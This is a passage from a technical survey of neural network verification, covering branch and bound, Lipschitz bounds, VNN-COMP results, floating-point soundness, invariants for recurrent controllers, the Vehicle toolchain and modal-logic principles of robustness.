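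Branch and bound repeats this step. It computes an enclosure for each case, sets aside the cases where the enclosure proves the requirement, and splits the others. Suppose 20 neurons could be active or inactive. If fixing three of them is enough to prove the requirement in one case, that proof covers all 2¹⁷ patterns of the remaining neurons. Once every neuron in a case is fixed, linear programming gives an exact answer, so the method is complete for ReLU networks, given exact arithmetic and enough time. However, verification is NP-hard, and the number of cases can grow exponentially.

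### Robustness as Scott-continuity

In *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022), Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues use domain theory to give these methods a common foundation. Like Edalat, they work with maps that send compact sets to compact sets. Such a map is robust if slightly enlarging the input set enlarges the output set only slightly. When the inputs and outputs come from compact metric spaces, a theorem by Eugenio Moggi and colleagues implies that the robust maps are exactly the Scott-continuous ones.

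Suppose a classifier labels the memory unit's state "low" below 0.5 and "high" from 0.5 upwards. As with a hard threshold, a measurement with any margin of error can't determine the label when the state is exactly 0.5. Every classifier on a box of inputs has such a point unless it always returns the same label, because its labels are separate while its inputs form a connected region.

Zhou and colleagues therefore allow several labels at once and prove that every classifier has a tightest robust approximation. To find its value for a set of inputs, we enlarge the set a little on all sides, collect the labels that occur, and keep those that remain however small the enlargement is. At 0.5 this gives "low or high", and at any other single state it gives the correct label. Every robust approximation of a classifier with at least two labels is ambiguous somewhere, but the tightest one is ambiguous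 only at the boundaries between labels, which typically have volume zero. It is an open problem whether the tightest approximation can be computed in general, so in practice people use approximations that are also ambiguous near the boundaries.

A regressor, whose output is a real number, has no such problem if it is continuous. Its tightest robust approximation is a robust extension of the network because it gives the exact output for each individual input. Interval arithmetic also provides a robust extension. Both ways of writing the memory unit give exact results for a single state and differ only for sets of states.

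### Bounding the slope

We can study a classifier's robustness by treating the scores behind its labels as the outputs of regressors. Suppose the score for "stop sign" is at least 0.6 higher than every other score at a given image, and the differences change by at most 30 per unit of distance. Then no other label can have the highest score within a distance of 0.6/30 = 0.02. The smallest valid value for the bound of 30 is the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of output change to input change. Proving that a radius is safe requires an upper bound on this constant, because an underestimate can give a radius that contains misclassified images.

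For a differentiable network, the Lipschitz constant over a box is the largest size of the gradient there. ReLU networks have bends where the gradient doesn't exist, so Edalat's L-derivative assigns each point a set of slopes instead. For a function of one variable, an interval b bounds the slope near x if, for all y and z close enough to x, f(y) − f(z) equals (y − z) times some number in b. The L-derivative at x is the intersection of all such intervals. For ReLU, it is 0 at negative numbers, 1 at positive numbers and [0, 1] at 0. With several inputs, convex sets of gradients replace the intervals. For functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, the L-derivative equals the Clarke gradient, which is the convex hull of the limits of ordinary gradients at points approaching x.

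Convex sets take a lot of computation to handle, so Zhou and colleagues enclose them in boxes and apply the chain rule layer by layer. They then search for the largest slope by repeatedly cutting the input region into smaller boxes. In the memory unit, each neuron's slope on the whole interval from 0 to 1 lies in [0, 2], so the difference between the slopes lies in [−2, 2] and its size in [0, 2]. Cutting the interval into halves and then quarters does not tighten the bounds on the size, because every piece touches a bend. After the third cut, the piece from 0.375 to 0.5 touches neither bend, and its slope is exactly 2. This matches the upper bound, so the largest slope is 2. The algorithm can now discard pieces such as [0, 0.125], where the slope is 0.

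Zhou and colleagues prove that the algorithm is sound, meaning that it always stops and its interval contains the true maximum of the slope bounds it is given. They also prove a form of completeness, in that the interval shrinks to that maximum as more cuts are made. A computability theorem shows that a program can produce these approximations with finite-precision numbers and can eventually confirm any bound that holds with some margin.

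For the result to be the network's own Lipschitz constant, the chain rule must be exact at every point. It is exact for differentiable networks and for ReLU networks in general position. With two inputs and one hidden layer, general position means that no two of the lines along which neurons switch are parallel and no three meet at a point. The network relu(x) − relu(x) violates this condition because both neurons switch at 0. Its output is always 0, but the chain rule gives slopes from −1 to 1 at that point. Networks that violate the condition have volume zero in the space of weights, but they can occur in practice because pruning can produce a neuron whose weights and bias are all 0, which also violates it.

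### Small networks, exact answers

Zhou and colleagues implemented the algorithm as lipDT, using interval arithmetic that rounds outwards. They first tested it on a random ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. The input region was a box of radius 10⁻⁷ around the point where both neurons switch.

| Method | Estimated Lipschitz constant | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
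| lipDT in C++ | 0.3227 | none | 8 ms |
| CLEVER, a statistical estimate | 0.2816 | −13% | 1,054 ms |
| SeqLip | 0.2130 | −34% | 2 ms |
| ZLip, lipMIP and FastLip | 0.0411 | −87% | 1 to 10 ms |

ZLip, lipMIP and FastLip are theoretically sound, so their error comes from floating-point arithmetic. All three caught up with lipDT once the box was large enough.

On a network with 784 inputs that recognises handwritten digits, lipDT needed 164 milliseconds, and the results of the same three methods were too low by less than one part in ten million. But this region required no cuts. Cutting it once along each of the 784 dimensions would have produced 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, and Zhou and colleagues put the practical limit at about ten inputs when cuts are necessary. The running time grows only about linearly with the network's depth and width.

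An exact method can still be useful for checking faster ones. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues tracked the Lipschitz constant of a network with one input and 3,000 hidden neurons during training. CLEVER's estimate was below 4 at every step they compared except one, where it jumped to about 127. Only lipDT could show that the jump was an error, because it computed the exact value, 2.4456.

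### How large a network can a verifier handle?

The best recent evidence comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. Each instance consists of a network, a requirement and a time limit. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one. The 2025 competition had 8 teams and 16 regular benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

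The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, and tightens the bounds by gradient ascent. Vibecheck, built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs.

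The tools can have bugs. The organisers counted one of α,β-CROWN's answers as incorrect, and 94 of those from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. One benchmark is meant to catch such errors. It uses ReLU networks translated from logical formulas, much as in the NP-hardness proof in the previous section, so the right answers are known in advance.

The networks vary widely in size:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Instances |
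|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 to 9,408 | 400 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 |

α,β-CROWN failed on only 209 regular instances in total, so it must have solved at least 191 of the 400 on networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. VGG16 is the largest network in the competition, but its presence there does not mean that any tool proved much about it. Some of its 18 instances change only one pixel.

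Language models are far larger. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, over 7,000 times as many as VGG16. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers and use a simpler component in place of the standard layer normalisation. They classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

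The sentence classifiers show how part of a language system can be verified without verifying a whole language model. One model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network then classifies the sentence from that list, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The benchmark defines a box around the numbers for a set of generated paraphrases of a question. A proof covers the small network's output for every point in the box, but it doesn't cover the model that produces the numbers, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

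Even networks trained for certification remain hard to verify. One set of benchmarks uses six image classifiers whose training included interval bounds. The network with the highest certified accuracy correctly classifies 83.5% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0% of the test images against changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range at every pixel. For changes of up to 8/255, the corresponding network had 57.2% accuracy, and 35.5% of the images could be certified. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 verification questions were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

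### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most of these proofs treat the network as a function on the real numbers, but the network runs in floating-point arithmetic. Suppose an output neuron adds 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴. The exact sum is 1. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so adding in this order gives 0. Adding 2²⁴ and −2²⁴ first gives 1. A classifier with a threshold at 0.5 would return different labels in the two cases.

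Rounding outwards during verification doesn't solve this. If the verifier adds the two large numbers first, it gets the interval [1, 1], which is a sound enclosure of the exact sum. A deployed network that adds the numbers in a different order outputs 0, which is outside the interval. The order can also vary from run to run when a processor does many additions in parallel. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that soundness for the real-valued network does not guarantee soundness for the deployed one. They also built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or order of operations, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks.

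Jia and Rinard reported a related problem in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), where they found inputs that violated a complete verifier's robustness claims. One remedy is to widen the bounds until they cover every order of operations and every way of rounding. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) describes a tool that does this by replacing the coefficients in its bounds with intervals and moving each term of a sum to the next representable number. This doubles the memory required and more than doubles the number of operations.

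Another approach is to verify the code that runs the network, including its rounding. However, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that software verifiers scale poorly to large networks, while specialised tools can prove some robustness properties for networks with over a million neurons.

To handle borderline counterexamples, the organisers of the 2026 competition ran each submitted input through one fixed version of a standard program. If the output missed the violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still got its points, but the organisers did not use the counterexample to penalise tools that had claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results reproducible but does not settle who is right in such cases, because the standard program also rounds.

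A proof covers the deployed network only if its margin for rounding errors allows for every order of operations that the network may use. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative. It stores every number with the same number of digits after the point, so the rounding error can be bounded in advance.

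## What can be proved about a network that runs for many steps?

We can bound the output of a recurrent network after ten steps by unrolling it into a feed-forward network with ten copies of its layers. But the result covers only those ten steps, so the network could still violate a requirement at the eleventh.

Suppose the memory unit receives an added input u between −0.1 and 0.1 at every step. Its next state is 2x − 0.5 + u, cut off at 0 and 1. We want a unit that stores a 1 to stay at 0.5 or above. If it starts at 0.599 and u is always −0.1, it moves to 0.598, 0.596, 0.592, 0.584, 0.568, 0.536 and then 0.472. An analysis that covers only six steps would miss this violation at the seventh.

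If the unit starts anywhere in [0.6, 1], however, its next state is at least 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.6, and the cut-off keeps it at or below 1. The same calculation applies at every later step, so the unit never leaves [0.6, 1], whatever inputs it receives. This makes [0.6, 1] an invariant, and checking a single step is enough to prove it.

The set [0.5, 1] expresses the requirement but is not an invariant, because the unit can move from 0.5 to 0.4. To prove the requirement, we must find a set inside [0.5, 1] that contains all the starting states and that the unit never leaves. Finding this set is the hard part of the proof, as it is for loops in ordinary programs.

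### Searching for an invariant

We can search for an invariant by fixing its form and leaving one number open. For sets [a, 1] with a > 0, the lowest possible next state is max(0, 2a − 0.6), which is at least a exactly when a ≥ 0.6. A verifier for feed-forward networks can check any one candidate by determining whether some state in the set and some allowed input lead outside it in a single pass.

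In 2020, Yuval Jacoby, Clark Barrett and Guy Katz proposed a method for recurrent networks that infers invariants for the network's internal state, so the analysis no longer needs a copy of the network for every step. But Marzari and Marchesini, in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), note that precise invariants are hard to compute for nonlinear networks, and that the ones found are often too loose to be useful.

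Sometimes we care only about where a run settles. Deep equilibrium networks, for example, output a fixed point. Abstract interpretation can enclose such a fixed point without enclosing every state on the way to it. Suppose training has changed the memory unit's rule to 0.5x + 0.25 + u, where u is constant during a run but could be anything from −0.1 to 0.1. Interval arithmetic maps [0.2, 0.8] to [0.25, 0.75], which lies inside the original interval. The rule halves the distance between any two states, so by Banach's theorem it has exactly one fixed point for each u, and that point lies in [0.2, 0.8]. Repeating the interval calculation tightens the enclosure towards [0.3, 0.7], the exact range of the fixed points.

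A run that starts at 0 begins outside this enclosure. An invariant for the run would have to include 0, but a bound on the final state doesn't have to. The argument requires a proof that every run converges to the same fixed point, so it doesn't work for the original memory unit, which has three fixed points.

### Agents with memory

Recurrent networks often control something, such as a vehicle, whose next state depends on the network's output. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) verifies one or more such networks together with their environment. Each network observes only part of the environment, which may have several possible next states. The requirements are written in linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The formula "eventually D" means that the unit will be in D at some time, which no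 single Hoare triple could express.

If a requirement concerns a fixed number of steps and the whole system is piecewise linear, an algorithm can decide whether the requirement holds. Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, so verification methods must sometimes return "unknown".

Over several steps, the errors of interval arithmetic add up. One of the paper's examples is a network with a stored value z, which starts at 0, and two inputs between 0 and 1:

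z → relu(relu(x₂ − x₁) − relu(x₁ + x₂) + z).

Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound on z of 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three, but z actually stays at 0 forever because x₂ − x₁ is never greater than x₁ + x₂. Hosseini and colleagues therefore try interval bounds first and, if these don't settle the question, encode all the steps exactly as linear constraints with some whole-number variables. The interval bounds still reduce the number of cases by identifying neurons that are always active or always inactive.

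Requirements without a time limit need other arguments:

| Requirement | To prove it | To refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Always φ | Find an invariant inside φ | Find one run that violates φ at some step |
| Eventually φ | Show that every run reaches φ within a fixed number of steps | Find a run that returns to an earlier state without reaching φ |

A run that returns to an earlier state is called a lasso, and it can repeat forever. If the memory unit is at 0.6 and u is always −0.1, the unit stays at 0.6. This lasso refutes "eventually D", where D is the cell [0.75, 1], because the unit never enters D.

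The paper's lasso algorithm, as printed, can report a loop that doesn't exist. It checks whether some state is possible at two different times, but two different runs may reach that state. Suppose the original memory unit, without added input, starts at either 0.6 or 0.7, and the requirement is that it eventually reaches 1. After one step, the possible states are 0.7 and 0.9. Since 0.7 is possible at both times, the algorithm would report a violation, although both runs reach 1. A correct test must check that a single run visits the same state twice.

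Hosseini and colleagues search for invariants in two directions. The first search starts from the initial states and adds successors until nothing new appears. The second starts from all states and applies the rule until the remaining states meet the requirement. Suppose the rule is 0.5x + 0.25, the initial state is 0, and the requirement is that the state never exceeds 0.7. The first search never finishes, because it keeps adding 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and so on. The second gives [0, 1], then [0.25, 0.75], then [0.375, 0.625], which lies below 0.7. Together with a check of the first two states of the run, this proves that the requirement holds. For the original memory unit, the second search makes no progress because the rule maps [0, 1] onto itself.

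In one experiment, the network had to balance a pole on a moving cart. The researchers report that a controller with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons keeps the pole within each of four angle limits forever, and each proof took less than 12 seconds. A controller with a single layer of 16 neurons violated all four limits. For a layer of 32 neurons, the search found an invariant for the tightest limit, π/40, in 41 seconds but timed out for π/30 and π/10. This is puzzling because a pole that stays within π/40 also stays within the looser limits.

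Another experiment bounded the tilt of a simulated lunar lander after a fixed number of steps. The times below are in seconds, for a limit of π/30.

| Steps | Unrolling (2019) | Direct encoding (2023) | New method (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 6 | under 0.1 |
| 5 | 8,649 | 78 | 50 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392 | 396 |

The order-of-magnitude improvement claimed in the abstract holds within the first three steps, where interval bounds alone settle the question. At ten steps, the new method is about four times as fast as its predecessor. These environments also involve sines and cosines, which the researchers replaced with piecewise linear approximations. A proof therefore applies to the approximate pole or lander, and extending it to the original simulation requires a bound on the approximation error.

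### Estimating how often a policy fails

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. A recurrent policy's action depends on its hidden state, which encodes what the agent has seen so far. An enclosure of the hidden states may include many that no real history produces, so a verifier may report failures that can't happen. Marzari and Marchesini's method, RNN-ProVe, therefore uses only hidden states that seem feasible to estimate how often a policy fails.

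During training, they record which hidden states occur in each situation, and they train a classifier to recognise feasible ones. To check a situation, such as standing next to an obstacle, they draw hidden states at random, discard those that the classifier rejects, and count how many of the rest lead to the wrong action. Hoeffding's inequality gives the sampling error. If p is the true rate and p̂ the rate among N independent samples, then

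Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²).

For a sampling error of at most two percentage points with 99.95% confidence, this requires about 10,400 accepted samples. Marzari and Marchesini add the classifier's measured error and a margin for the uncertainty of that measurement. They tested policies that steer an agent through a grid with obstacles, and pairs of policies that push a box together. With a million samples and 99% confidence, they report:

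| Task | Estimated violation rate | Error margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 grid | 1.42% | 1.00 |
| Navigation, 8 × 8 grid | 13.37% | 1.05 |
| Navigation, 16 × 16 grid | 0.79% | 2.61 |
| Box pushing, 10 × 10 grid | 1.18% | 1.76 |
| Box pushing, 20 × 20 grid | 1.73% | 2.12 |

Each estimate took less than 0.05 seconds. An exact method that used the same classifier took 216 seconds on the smallest grid and 1,051 seconds on the next. It gave similar rates, 1.43% and 13.01%, but ran out of time on the 16 × 16 grid. Sampling without the classifier to filter out infeasible states gave a much higher rate on the smallest grid, 23.87%.

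In the last three rows, the margin is larger than the estimate, so the results are compatible with no violations. The method is also poor at ruling out rare failures, as Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge. Even with a perfect classifier, a margin of one in a million at 99% confidence would require more than 2.6 trillion accepted samples.

The method gives every accepted hidden state equal weight, regardless of how often the agent is in it. For example, the memory unit is at exactly 0 or 1 nearly all the time, but a state drawn uniformly from the interval is almost never either. A fault that occurs only at 1 would therefore have an estimated rate of zero, even though it could affect half of all runs. The classifier also learns only from histories in training, so it may reject hidden states that first occur in use.

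The guarantee also has a gap, because the theorem concerns violations as a share of all hidden states, while the table reports them as a share of the accepted ones. On the 4 × 4 grid, the classifier accepted about 127,000 of the million samples, so a rate of 1.42% among these is about 0.18% of all hidden states. The difference also affects the error margin. On the 16 × 16 grid, the classifier was wrong 1.64% of the time. If it wrongly accepted 1.64% of all samples, these would make up about 13% of the accepted ones, and the reported rate could be off by far more than 2.61 points.

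### From metres to input vectors

A car's safety requirement is about metres, but its network receives numbers that a program has rescaled. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, use "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about the two. If e turns a real situation into an input vector, f is the network and u turns its output into an action, then the surrounding program s uses the combined function u∘f∘e. A proof about the whole system has three parts:

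1. The program s is safe with any function that has a property Φ, stated in real-world terms.
2. If a network has a property Ξ, stated in terms of vectors, then combining it with e and u gives a function with property Φ.
3. The actual network f has property Ξ.

Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. At each step the wind speed changes by at most 1, and the sensor's reading of the car's position is wrong by at most 0.25. From the current reading s′ and the previous reading s, the network computes a change in sideways velocity, c. The property Φ is that if both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25, then

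|c + 2s′ − s| < 1.25.

To see why this keeps the car on the road, let p and p′ be the previous and current positions, measured from the middle. The car's last movement, p′ − p, was the sum of its velocity and the wind speed. Its next movement is this sum plus c plus the change in wind, δ. The next position is therefore 2p′ − p + c + δ. Write c as −2s′ + s + η, with η smaller than 1.25 in size, and the readings as s = p + ε and s′ = p′ + ε′. The positions then cancel, and the next position is

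ε − 2ε′ + η + δ,

which is less than 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 + 1 = 3 in size. The car is still on the road, so its next reading is again within 3.25 of the middle, and the argument repeats. If the car starts at rest in the middle with no wind, it never leaves the road.

The network doesn't receive s′ and s in metres. The function e first turns each reading x into (x + 4)/8. In terms of the rescaled inputs a and b, the requirement is that for all a and b between 0.09375 and 0.90625,

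2.75 < c + 16a − 8b < 5.25.

Few engineers would recognise this as a statement about staying on a road. If someone derives it incorrectly by hand, a verifier may prove a statement that is true of the network but does not show that the car stays on the road.

In the Vehicle language, the user writes Φ, e and u once. The compiler derives the statement about vectors and passes it to Marabou, a neural network verifier. The compiler also generates a loss function that penalises violations during training, and a version of Φ for an interactive theorem prover, which checks each step of a proof that a person constructs. Training with this loss doesn't guarantee that the network satisfies Φ, so Marabou still has to check the trained network.

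The embedding gap can be harder to close when the data are not continuous. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the example of an input that is either "Yes", encoded as 0, or "No", encoded as 1. Verifiers usually allow the whole interval from 0 to 1, because treating each value as a separate case makes verification much slower. A verifier may then find a counterexample at 0.97, which represents neither answer.

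### Proofs without a time limit

Automated tools that analyse a network and its physical environment together can rarely handle more than a few hundred steps. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by proving the network's properties and the system's safety separately. Marabou proves a statement about one pass through the network, and a theorem prover uses this to show by induction that the system stays safe forever. The paper connects Vehicle to four theorem provers, Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and proves the car's safety in each.

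They also verified a simulated device that administers the antibiotic vancomycin. The drug concentration changes continuously, whereas the car's model moves in steps. The network chooses each dose from the current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. After a dose, the concentration in the blood rises to a peak and then declines. In the model, doses must be far enough apart for the concentration to peak after each one before the next is given.

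When the device gives a new dose, the drug from all earlier doses is therefore already declining. The total concentration can never exceed its present value plus the peak the new dose would produce alone. If the concentration is now 12 and the limit is 20, any dose with a peak of at most 8 is safe. Marabou verified that a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons always chooses a dose that keeps this sum within the limit. The rest of the argument is a Rocq proof of about 1,200 lines, which uses calculus to find the peak and induction on the number of doses.

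The Rocq proof holds for any positive, unequal rates of absorption and elimination, but Marabou checks the network only for particular rates, so different rates require a new check. The requirement only prevents overdoses, so a network that never gave any vancomycin would satisfy it. Like the car example, this one is small and uses a simplified model of the environment.

### Proofs that travel with the code

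The theorem provers take the network's property as an axiom or an assumption without checking Marabou's result, so the final theorem depends on Marabou and the Vehicle compiler having no relevant bugs. Vehicle stores a fingerprint of the network file with the result. The Agda and Rocq versions use it to detect whether someone has retrained the network since the check, but the other two don't yet.

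With proof-carrying code, the supplier of a program also provides a proof that the user can check, so the user doesn't need to trust the supplier. Daggitt and colleagues see Vehicle as a step towards doing this for programs that contain neural networks. The difficulty is proving that no counterexample exists, since nobody knows of a short certificate for that in general.

For a single linear case, the proof can be very short. Suppose the memory unit with added input could leave [0.6, 1] in one step. Then some x ≥ 0.6 and u ≥ −0.1 would satisfy 2x − 0.5 + u < 0.6, that is, 2x + u < 1.1. But adding twice the inequality x ≥ 0.6 to u ≥ −0.1 gives 2x + u ≥ 1.1, a contradiction. The multipliers of these two inequalities, 2 and 1, are the whole certificate, and checking it takes only multiplication and addition. A larger network needs such a certificate for each case the verifier examined, so the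 full proof can be very long.

Marabou can produce certificates for several piecewise linear activation functions. Cordeiro and colleagues report that the tool's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make rounding errors of its own. Another checker, written in Imandra, uses exact arithmetic but is slower. Vehicle doesn't yet pass Marabou's certificates to the theorem provers.

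### Is this a job for programming-language research?

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that verification needs better languages as well as faster algorithms. When they wrote, the standard format for requirements, VNN-LIB, had no formally defined meaning, so nobody could prove that a tool interpreted it correctly. It could refer to only one network at a time, and a robustness requirement that takes one line of mathematics could take a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB. The standard format for networks was just as vague. Its documentation described the convolution operator as something that "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output".

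They list five features that verification needs: a rigorous semantics, a way to close the embedding gap, a way to close the gap between the verified network and its implementation, proof certificates, and support for training. None of the eight tools they compare has all five. Ideally, they would like a single language for writing the training process, the network and its requirements, with types expressive enough to state those requirements.

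This argument is convincing about errors between tools, since a proof is of little use if the training program, the verifier and the theorem prover each work with a different requirement. But a better language doesn't make verification itself any easier. Vehicle can't prove anything about a network that Marabou can't, and it rejects requirements that have nonlinear constraints or that nest "every" and "some" inside each other. α,β-CROWN, the most successful verifier in competitions, has none of the five features, so the progress on larger networks has come from algorithms.

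A single language would also have to handle large networks. According to Daggitt and colleagues, the largest network verified entirely inside an interactive theorem prover by 2025 had a few hundred neurons. They designed Vehicle to keep the network outside the prover for this reason. With images and text, the usual problem is that there is no stated requirement to verify, and no language can supply one.

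### Does training converge?

Training is also a long run, but its data are random, so we can rarely expect a guarantee for every possible run. The start of a run consists of the initial weights and the infinite stream of data. Hornischer argues that if training converges fast enough on average, it converges from every algorithmically random start.

A start is algorithmically random if it passes every computable statistical test. Such a test is a list of sets V₁, V₂, V₃, … whose probabilities have a finite sum. If a start is in one of the sets, a program must be able to confirm this. A start fails the test if it is in infinitely many of the sets. For example, suppose there are two equally likely batches of data, and let Vₙ contain the starts whose first n batches are all the same. Vₙ has probability 2/2ⁿ, and a stream that repeats one batch forever fails because it is in every Vₙ. There are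 only countably many tests, and a start fails each one with probability zero, so almost every start is random.

Let Dₙ be the distance between the weights after n steps and the weights that training should reach. By Markov's inequality, the probability that Dₙ exceeds a is at most the average of Dₙ divided by a. This is because if Dₙ exceeds a with probability p, those cases alone contribute at least p × a to the average.

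Suppose the average of Dₙ is at most 1/n². The probability that Dₙ exceeds 0.01 is then at most 100/n². These probabilities have a finite sum, so if a program can compute Dₙ to any precision, the sets of starts with Dₙ > 0.01 form a test. A random start lies in only finitely many of these sets, so after some step Dₙ never exceeds 0.01. The same argument works for every smaller positive distance, so Dₙ tends to 0.

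The inequality also gives a bound that holds over infinitely many training steps. The sum of 100/n² over all n above 1,000 is less than 0.1, so with a probability of at least 90%, the weights stay within 0.01 of their limit at every step after the thousandth.

The assumption about averages is strong because it requires their sum to be finite, as it is for 1/n² but not for 1/n or 1/√n. Suppose a model has one weight, which is always the average of the batches so far, and each batch is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The weight converges to 0.5 for every random stream, by the law of large numbers. But its average distance from 0.5 shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, and is still about 0.004 after 10,000 batches. The argument therefore doesn't cover one of the simplest learning rules that converge. We can partly repair it by looking only at steps 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on, where the averages have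 a finite sum, but we need a separate proof that the weight stays close to 0.5 between those steps.

The argument assumes that the average distance shrinks, but for a deep network, proving that it shrinks at all is usually the main difficulty. The argument also doesn't strictly apply to most training runs, because they take their starting weights and data order from a pseudo-random generator. The generator computes its whole output from a short seed, and no computable stream is algorithmically random. The stream fails the test in which Vₙ contains all starts whose first n batches match the generator's output.

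## Can reasonable robustness requirements contradict one another?

A verifier checks whether a network meets a requirement, but someone has to write the requirement first, which is harder than it looks for robustness. In *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, Hornischer (2026) proves that four reasonable-sounding principles together rule out every behaviour that a small change to the input could switch on or off.

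### Stable properties

A property φ holds stably at a state, written □φ, if it holds there and at all sufficiently similar states. (This □ is different from the one in the logic of Hoare triples, which meant "next".) Modal logic has two ways to make "sufficiently similar" precise.

On the Kripke reading, we fix a distance ε in advance, and □φ holds at a state x if φ holds at every state less than ε away from x. On the topological reading, □φ holds at x if φ holds everywhere within some distance of x, however small. This distance can differ from state to state.

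The memory unit settles at 1 from every state above 0.5. On the topological reading, "the state settles at 1" holds stably at 0.501, because it also holds at every state less than 0.001 away. The same argument works for any state above 0.5, so the property is stable wherever it holds. On the Kripke reading with ε = 0.01, the property does not hold stably at 0.501, because 0.495 is within 0.01 of it and settles at 0. The property "the state settles at neither 0 nor 1" holds only at 0.5, so it never holds stably on either reading.

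We also need ◇φ, which means that "not φ" does not hold stably. On the Kripke reading, this means that φ holds at some state closer than ε to x. On the topological reading, it means that φ holds at x or at states arbitrarily close to x.

### Four principles

Let T be the list of behaviours for which we want to trust a network. Hornischer does not define T and assumes only the following. In the examples, φ is "the network outputs 'speed limit'".

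| Principle | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factivity | □φ → φ | If the network robustly outputs "speed limit" on an image, it outputs "speed limit" on that image. |
| Robustness | φ → □φ | If it outputs "speed limit" on an image, it also does so on all sufficiently similar images. |
| Countermodels | ¬φ → □¬φ holds somewhere | If it doesn't output "speed limit" on some image, there is an image on which it robustly doesn't. |
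| Moore-closure | If φ is in T, so is φ ∨ □¬φ | If "speed limit" is on the list, so is "nobody can trick the network into 'speed limit'". |

Factivity applies to every property, and the other principles apply to every φ in T. Robustness rules out the well-known attack in which a small sticker on a stop sign makes a network output "speed limit". Countermodels is easy to satisfy in this example, since a completely black image should suffice. Moore-closure is less obvious. The property φ ∨ □¬φ holds when the network either already outputs "speed limit" or will not do so after any sufficiently small change. We would like to know this before trusting the network at a junction.

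The theorem states that if all four principles hold, then □φ and ◇φ are equivalent for every φ in T. This means that if one sufficiently similar image produces "speed limit", all of them do. Such a behaviour has no decision boundary. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) defines the decision boundary between two classes as the set of inputs at which an arbitrarily small change can switch the label from one class to the other.

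Hornischer's 2021 thesis presents the result as an inconsistency. It makes Factivity part of the logic, calls Robustness "verifiability", and adds a principle of non-triviality. In the chapter's introduction, this principle is that some property on the list is true at some state without being stably true. That directly contradicts verifiability, so the other principles would be unnecessary. The formal version requires only that, for some φ on the list, □φ, φ and ◇φ are not all equivalent. If φ is "the state settles at 1", this condition is met on the topological reading, because at 0.5 φ is false but ◇φ is true.

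The thesis also gives a dual version of the theorem for scientific hypotheses, which should be falsifiable rather than verifiable. If the hypothesis "this chair weighs at most 4 kg" is false, a precise enough scale can refute it. The hypothesis also has a standard model, a state in which it is stably true, such as a weight of 3 kg. In this version, the closure principle adds "φ, but not stably φ" to the list. For the chair, this is true only at exactly 4 kg, so no scale could confirm it, and it has no standard model.

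### The proof

Suppose that φ is in T and that φ is false but not stably false at some state s. We derive a contradiction as follows.

1. Let ψ be φ ∨ □¬φ. By Moore-closure, ψ is in T.
2. At s, φ is false and □¬φ is false, so ψ is false.
3. By Countermodels, there is a state s′ at which ψ is stably false. This means that □(¬φ ∧ ¬□¬φ) holds at s′.
4. If two properties hold together at all similar states, each of them does. So □¬φ and □¬□¬φ both hold at s′.
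5. By Factivity, □¬□¬φ implies ¬□¬φ. But □¬φ also holds at s′, which is a contradiction.

Therefore no such state s exists, and φ is stably false wherever it is false. By Robustness, φ is also stably true wherever it is true, so no state lies on a boundary between the two.

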